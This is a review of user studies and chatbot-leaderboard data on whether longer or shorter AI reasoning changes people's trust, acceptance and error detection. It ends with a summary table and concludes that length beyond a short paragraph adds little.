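In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people whether they would accept a model's answers to factual questions. Some answers came with correct reasoning and others with reasoning that contained a planted flaw. In the published example, both versions reach the correct answer that Miami isn't on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning first places Miami in California.

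People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. A closing sentence about the model's confidence made a larger difference. Acceptance was 96% when that sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence, and 84% when it expressed doubt. Each participant saw only six answers, so these effect sizes are rough.

Someone who knows where Miami is can notice the mistake about California and still accept the answer because it is right, so the 86% doesn't show that people missed the flaw. If the other items followed the same pattern, accepting an answer was never a mistake in this experiment, and the acceptance rate can't measure how well people found errors. To learn whether people noticed the errors, a researcher has to ask about the reasoning separately from the answer and include some flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

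Participants described themselves as careful readers. One wrote, "I read it and examined the rationalization behind it", and another liked being able to "see where the bad information was coming from". Sun and colleagues treat such comments as evidence that people use a model's reasoning to audit it. They may be right, but the comments are self-reports. Sun and colleagues could have asked participants to click on the sentence that puts Miami in California, which would have taken a few seconds and shown how many had found it.

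## Testing whether shorter reasoning is trusted more

Reasoning that is easier to follow isn't necessarily trusted more, and people who trust it more may be no better at judging the answer. People who rated DeepSeek R1's reasoning found the summaries easier to follow than the traces, but in the exam study by Palod and colleagues, false trust was almost the same with both. A study of length therefore needs to measure ease of reading, trust and accuracy in judging the answer separately.

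| Question | What to measure | Result that would favour the shorter text |
|---|---|---|
| Is it easier to read? | Reading time, ratings of effort | Less time or effort |
| Do people trust it more? | Confidence in the answer, share of answers accepted | Higher confidence or acceptance, whether or not the answers are right |
| Does it help people judge the answer? | Acceptance of right answers compared with wrong ones | A wider gap between the two |

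### Changing the length without changing the argument

To test whether length itself affects trust, a researcher has to add words without adding reasons. There are several ways to do this with the complete pens trace.

| Addition | Invented wording | What else changes besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Wordier sentences | "The question asks about 12 pens, and 12 pens can be split into 4 groups with 3 pens in each group. The price of each one of these groups is 2 pounds. If we now multiply 4 by 2, we get 8, which means that the total price of the 12 pens is 8 pounds." | Very little |
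| A repeated check | "Let me check. 4 × 2 = 8." | The model seems more careful |
| A second argument | "Also, 3 pens cost 2 pounds, so 6 cost 4 and 12 cost 8." | The reader has more evidence |
| A rejected attempt | "Each pen costs 2 pounds? No, 3 pens cost 2 pounds." | The reader sees a mistake and its correction |

The wordier version makes the original 23-word argument in 55 words, counting numbers and symbols as words. If people trust it more, length is a plausible reason. If they trust the version with the second argument more, they may be responding to better evidence. A researcher can separate these effects by writing one argument and both arguments in a compact style and a wordy style, which gives four versions. Each version needs a counterpart with a wrong answer, or the study can't show whether people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

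Even the wordier version isn't a perfect control, because padding can make a writer seem less competent. Before the study starts, a few people could list the claims in each version to check that they match. The researcher should also keep the layout and expressions of certainty the same across versions, and either record reading time or give participants enough time to read the longest version.

Few studies use matched texts like these. It is quicker to tell a model to use fewer words, cut a text off after its first reason, take long and short texts from different models, or sort existing explanations by word count. All of these change the content along with the length.

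The study also has to be large, since the effects are usually small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 70% to 75%, a researcher needs about 1,250 judgements of each version, and more if the same people make many of them.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that length raises confidence. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. The models chose their answers first and explained them afterwards.

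The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest only stated how sure the model was of its answer, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and had a median of 9 words. For the middle length, the researchers told the model to use as few words as possible, which gave medians of 24 to 34 words depending on the model. For the longest, they gave no instruction about length and got medians of 64 to 115 words. Explanations of every length were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

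People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it made none. The evidence that short explanations raised confidence above the bare statements was stronger, with a Bayes factor of more than 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so a small but consistent difference could produce a factor of 25.

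The longer explanations didn't help people judge the answers. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements. The data were about four times as likely if the two kinds of explanation were equally useful as if they differed.

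That comparison may have missed a modest benefit from the explanations, because the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" without regard to whether the model had good grounds for confidence, and people relied heavily on those words. With the models' ordinary explanations, written without instructions to use such words, people scored 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers did much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

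When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A brief, accurate statement of certainty therefore helped them more than a hundred-word explanation did.

The instruction to be brief also changed the content of the explanations. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. The long, confident explanation correctly gave the reason that the carts are now moving together. The short one gave the false reason that velocity is "conserved in collisions", when it is momentum that is conserved. Anyone who knew some physics had good reason to be less confident after reading the short version. Most participants didn't have that knowledge, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that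 they took length as a sign of accuracy. To confirm this, researchers would have to lengthen explanations without improving them.

### One reason or three

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) came closer to varying length alone, because its brief reasoning was the beginning of its extensive reasoning. In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers, in three groups of about 250. One group saw only a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, another saw the recommendation with brief reasoning, and the third saw it with extensive reasoning.

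The brief text gave one reason for the recommendation, and the extensive text gave the same reason plus two more. In the published example, the brief text has about 60 words and the extensive one nearly 180. Both came from Gemini's much longer reasoning, and the prompt for the extensive version asked for reasons that supported the final decision. Participants therefore read one-sided summaries rather than a reasoning trace that included doubts and wrong turns.

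Each person judged 40 candidates, once before seeing the model's recommendation and once after. For the first 20, both the person and the model had scores for education and experience. For the last 20, the person also had a score for personality fit, which mattered most in the formula that defined a good hire. The researchers told people that the model didn't have this score.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without extra information | Agreement with extra information | Gain in accuracy from extra information |
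|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

With the extra information, people who saw either kind of reasoning followed the recommendation about four percentage points more often than those who saw none. Tripling the length of the reasoning added only 0.4 points, even though the longer text contained two more reasons.

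This agreement measures reliance, although Chen and colleagues call it trust. The distinction matters because following the model was a good idea in the first half of the experiment, when the model was more accurate than people working alone, but a disadvantage in the second half, when people had the means to do better than the model.

The smaller gain in accuracy is less clear evidence of harm. Chen and colleagues say that people who saw reasoning did slightly better in the first half, which left them less room to improve. If everyone finished on 85%, for example, people who started on 67% would gain 18 points and people who started on 69% would gain 16, entirely because of their different starting points. Accuracy in the second half is a better test of whether reasoning made people neglect what they knew.

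The experiment also controlled for part of the waiting time. The reasoning appeared at 20 words per second, and people shown no reasoning watched an "AI is thinking" animation for as long as the brief text took to appear. The extensive text in the published example would have taken about six seconds longer than the brief one. If people trusted the extensive reasoning slightly more, the longer wait could be part of the reason.

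### From 50 to 1,000 characters

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) found a similar result over a wider range of lengths in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, which studied people choosing a route with advice from an AI system. In their first experiment, explanations of 100 and 300 Japanese characters both raised trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, and the two lengths did not differ significantly. They estimate that 100 characters is about 50 English words, so 300 would be about 150.

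Their second experiment used explanations of 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 characters, equivalent to roughly 25 to 500 English words. People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ among the three longer lengths. Trust ratings did not change with length, so asking people only how much they trusted the system would have missed the effect on their behavior.

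Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that people's decisions stop changing above about 100 characters. The exact threshold is uncertain because they report an advantage over 50 characters for 300 and 1,000 characters, but not for 100. Choosing a route in this task was also partly a matter of taste, so the experiment can't show whether people accepted better advice or just accepted advice more often.

### Full traces against summaries

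The longest texts in Maehigashi and Yamada's study were much shorter than many reasoning traces. The LSAT experiment by Fernandes and colleagues used the model's unedited traces and measured all three outcomes to some extent.

| Measure | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 100 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
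| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| How well confidence separated their right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

People trusted the system more when they saw either kind of reasoning, but which kind they saw made little difference. The difference was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.18, calculated from the published standard deviations. Summaries could therefore be trusted slightly more or slightly less, but a large difference is unlikely.

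The workload scores are surprising because people had found R1's traces tiring in the earlier ratings. LSAT problems are hard, which may have hidden the effort of reading the trace, and people could also skim it. Only 19 of the 183 people in the full-trace group described the trace as a burden in their comments. Summaries didn't save time either. People given summaries took 59 minutes on average to finish the study, compared with 51 for those given full traces and 43 for those given only answers.

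People who saw full traces solved fewer problems, but length may not be the reason. Their traces came from a different model, whose explanations may have made its mistakes more persuasive. They also had to click a button to see the model's answer, whereas the summary and answer appeared together. Fernandes and colleagues added the button to encourage people to think first, and argue that it should have helped. But the button could also have hurt if some people misread a long trace and never checked the answer it led to.

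The comments offer weak evidence that long traces made people more passive. About 35% of people in the full-trace group mainly took their answers from the model, compared with about 28% in the summary group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

Fernandes and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment in which one model writes the traces and a program summarizes them. They also suggest varying the button separately from the length. Such a study would show whether reading the full trace makes people do worse, although a summary would still leave out some of the content.

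The comparison between summaries and answers alone has neither problem, because GPT-5 produced both and nobody had to click. Summaries raised trust without helping people solve more problems, and people still overestimated the number they had solved by about two. If the company wants users to know when they are wrong, the extra trust doesn't help them.

### Is there a best length for catching errors?

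People might catch the most errors in medium-length texts if short ones give them too little to check and long ones tire them out. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 24 professionals in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. Each judged 15 GPT-5 responses to questions from a critical-thinking test, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Eight responses were right and seven contained a planted error.

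The researchers sorted the 15 responses by word count, from 42 to 150 words, and divided them into thirds. They did not write short and long versions of the same response. The table shows the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Length | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% (53–85%) | 25% (13–42%) |
| Medium | 81% (72–88%) | 54% (36–71%) |
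| Long | 80% (54–93%) | 31% (17–49%) |

The apparent advantage of medium-length responses is based on only seven wrong responses across three lengths, an average of just over two per length, so one unusually obvious error could explain all of it. The intervals for catching wrong responses also overlap, and the statistical model accounted for differences between questions but not between people.

The results for short responses are another reason to suspect that differences between the questions affected the ratings. People accepted about 76% of the wrong short responses and 72% of the right ones, so they couldn't tell them apart. d′, which measures how well people separate right from wrong responses, was −0.1 for short responses, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones. It seems unlikely that having 50 words instead of 70 would make a response impossible to judge. The short wrong responses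 may have dealt with harder questions.

Friedman and colleagues put every error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. A careful reader could therefore find the error by noticing that the last line contradicted the rest, as one participant did, writing that "there is a switch at the end". Length would probably matter more if readers had to find a faulty step in the middle of a long argument.

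The researchers recommend a follow-up study that presents the same information in 50, 100 and 150 words. Because every question would appear at all three lengths, differences in question difficulty could no longer favour one length. Results for traces of up to 150 words would still be weak evidence about traces of several thousand.

### Length in votes between chatbots

Much larger datasets come from leaderboards that rank chatbots by popular vote. A user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Users rate the answers rather than the reasoning, and they can prefer an answer without trusting it. Still, their votes show how people respond to length when nobody has told them to look for errors.

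In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These raw figures don't show that the extra length caused the wins. If better models tend to write more, longer answers will win more often even if voters don't care about length.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. They took account of which model wrote each answer, as well as bold text, lists, vocabulary and other features that often go with length. Longer answers still had an advantage, though a much smaller one. When one answer was longer by one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference, its odds of winning were 8.3% higher. Between two equally good models, the longer answer would win about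 52% of votes instead of 50%.

Extra length had a far greater advantage among short answers. Below the median length of 691 tokens, the same relative difference in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, or about 59% of votes between equal models. Above the median, it went with only 6.3% higher odds. Voters seem to have wanted more when an answer was brief but cared little about extra length once it was substantial.

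*compar:IA* (2026), which describes how the leaderboard collects its votes, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. A preference for length can also conflict with safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, but that preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria that mattered most for safety.

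### How leaderboards correct for length

Leaderboards usually turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. To correct for length, the people running the leaderboard add another term:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + c × difference in length)

The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1, and c is the effect of length, which the model estimates from the votes. A chatbot that often writes long answers gets less credit for wins that length alone would predict. The model can separate a chatbot's strength from the effect of length because the chatbot's answers vary in length. If it also wins with the shorter answer, its strength must account for those wins.

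LMSYS (2024) corrected the ranking on its leaderboard, now called Arena, for answer length and counts of headers, bold text and lists. Compar:IA applies a similar correction by default. Scale AI corrects for length, formatting and loading time. In its September 2025 ranking, the length correction alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, because both tended to write long answers.

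Longer reasoning usually means a longer wait. Scale AI found that voters tended to prefer slower answers and suggested that they may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. In an experiment with live models, people might therefore prefer long reasoning even if they never read it. Showing every version after the same delay would remove this problem.

The corrections can change rankings substantially. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the correction raised GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. The corrected order isn't necessarily more accurate, even if many people would find it more believable. A long answer may win because it covers something the short one left out, and correcting for length then removes credit the long answer deserved.

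Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether their corrected rankings agreed better with tests of model capability. The main comparison covered 38 models and used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Correcting for formatting lowered it to 0.70, and also correcting for length and language lowered it to 0.64. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be chance, but there was no sign that either correction improved agreement. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and corrected rankings, and say that only an experiment with fixed content can show how much of the preference is bias.

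A researcher running such an experiment can use the same formula for side-by-side choices between long and short reasoning. Some raters may like long texts and others dislike them, and a single value of c would average the two groups. *Skewed Score* (2025) shows how to estimate the effect of length for each grader as well as the average effect. This requires several choices from each person and a record of who made them, which the Compar:IA data lack.

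### The studies side by side

The table groups the results by outcome. Word counts for Chen and colleagues come from their published example.

| Outcome | Study | Lengths compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | Fernandes and colleagues | No reasoning, summary, full trace | No significant difference in workload |
| Confidence in the answer | Steyvers and colleagues | About 9, 24–34 and 64–115 words | Higher at each step |
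| Rated trust | Fernandes and colleagues | No reasoning, summary, full trace | 3.61, 3.83 and 3.80 out of 5 |
| Rated trust | Maehigashi and Yamada | 50 to 1,000 Japanese characters | No effect of length |
| Acceptance | Maehigashi and Yamada | 50 to 1,000 Japanese characters | Higher at 300 and 1,000 than at 50 |
| Acceptance | Chen and colleagues | None, about 60 and about 180 words | 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7% with extra information |
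| Preference | Zilinskas and colleagues | Ordinary chat answers, median 691 tokens | Longer answers won slightly more often |
| Telling right from wrong | Steyvers and colleagues | About 9 and 64–115 words | No benefit from the longer text |
| Catching wrong answers | Friedman and colleagues | 42 to 150 words, in thirds | 25%, 54% and 31%, from seven wrong answers |

None of these studies found that people trusted shorter reasoning more. When length affected people's confidence in the answer or their acceptance of it, longer reasoning increased them, mostly when it went from nothing or about a sentence to a short paragraph. Beyond roughly 50 or 60 words, adding more usually made little difference, and people trusted full traces about as much as summaries.

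This pattern appears in hiring decisions, route choices and logic problems, which makes it more believable than any single result. Content may partly explain it, since the first reason in an explanation is often the best one and later reasons add less. There is no comparable evidence that a particular length helps people judge answers. Shorter reasoning can be easier to read, as the ratings of R1's traces suggest, but a company that shortens it for that reason shouldn't expect users to trust it more or catch more mistakes.
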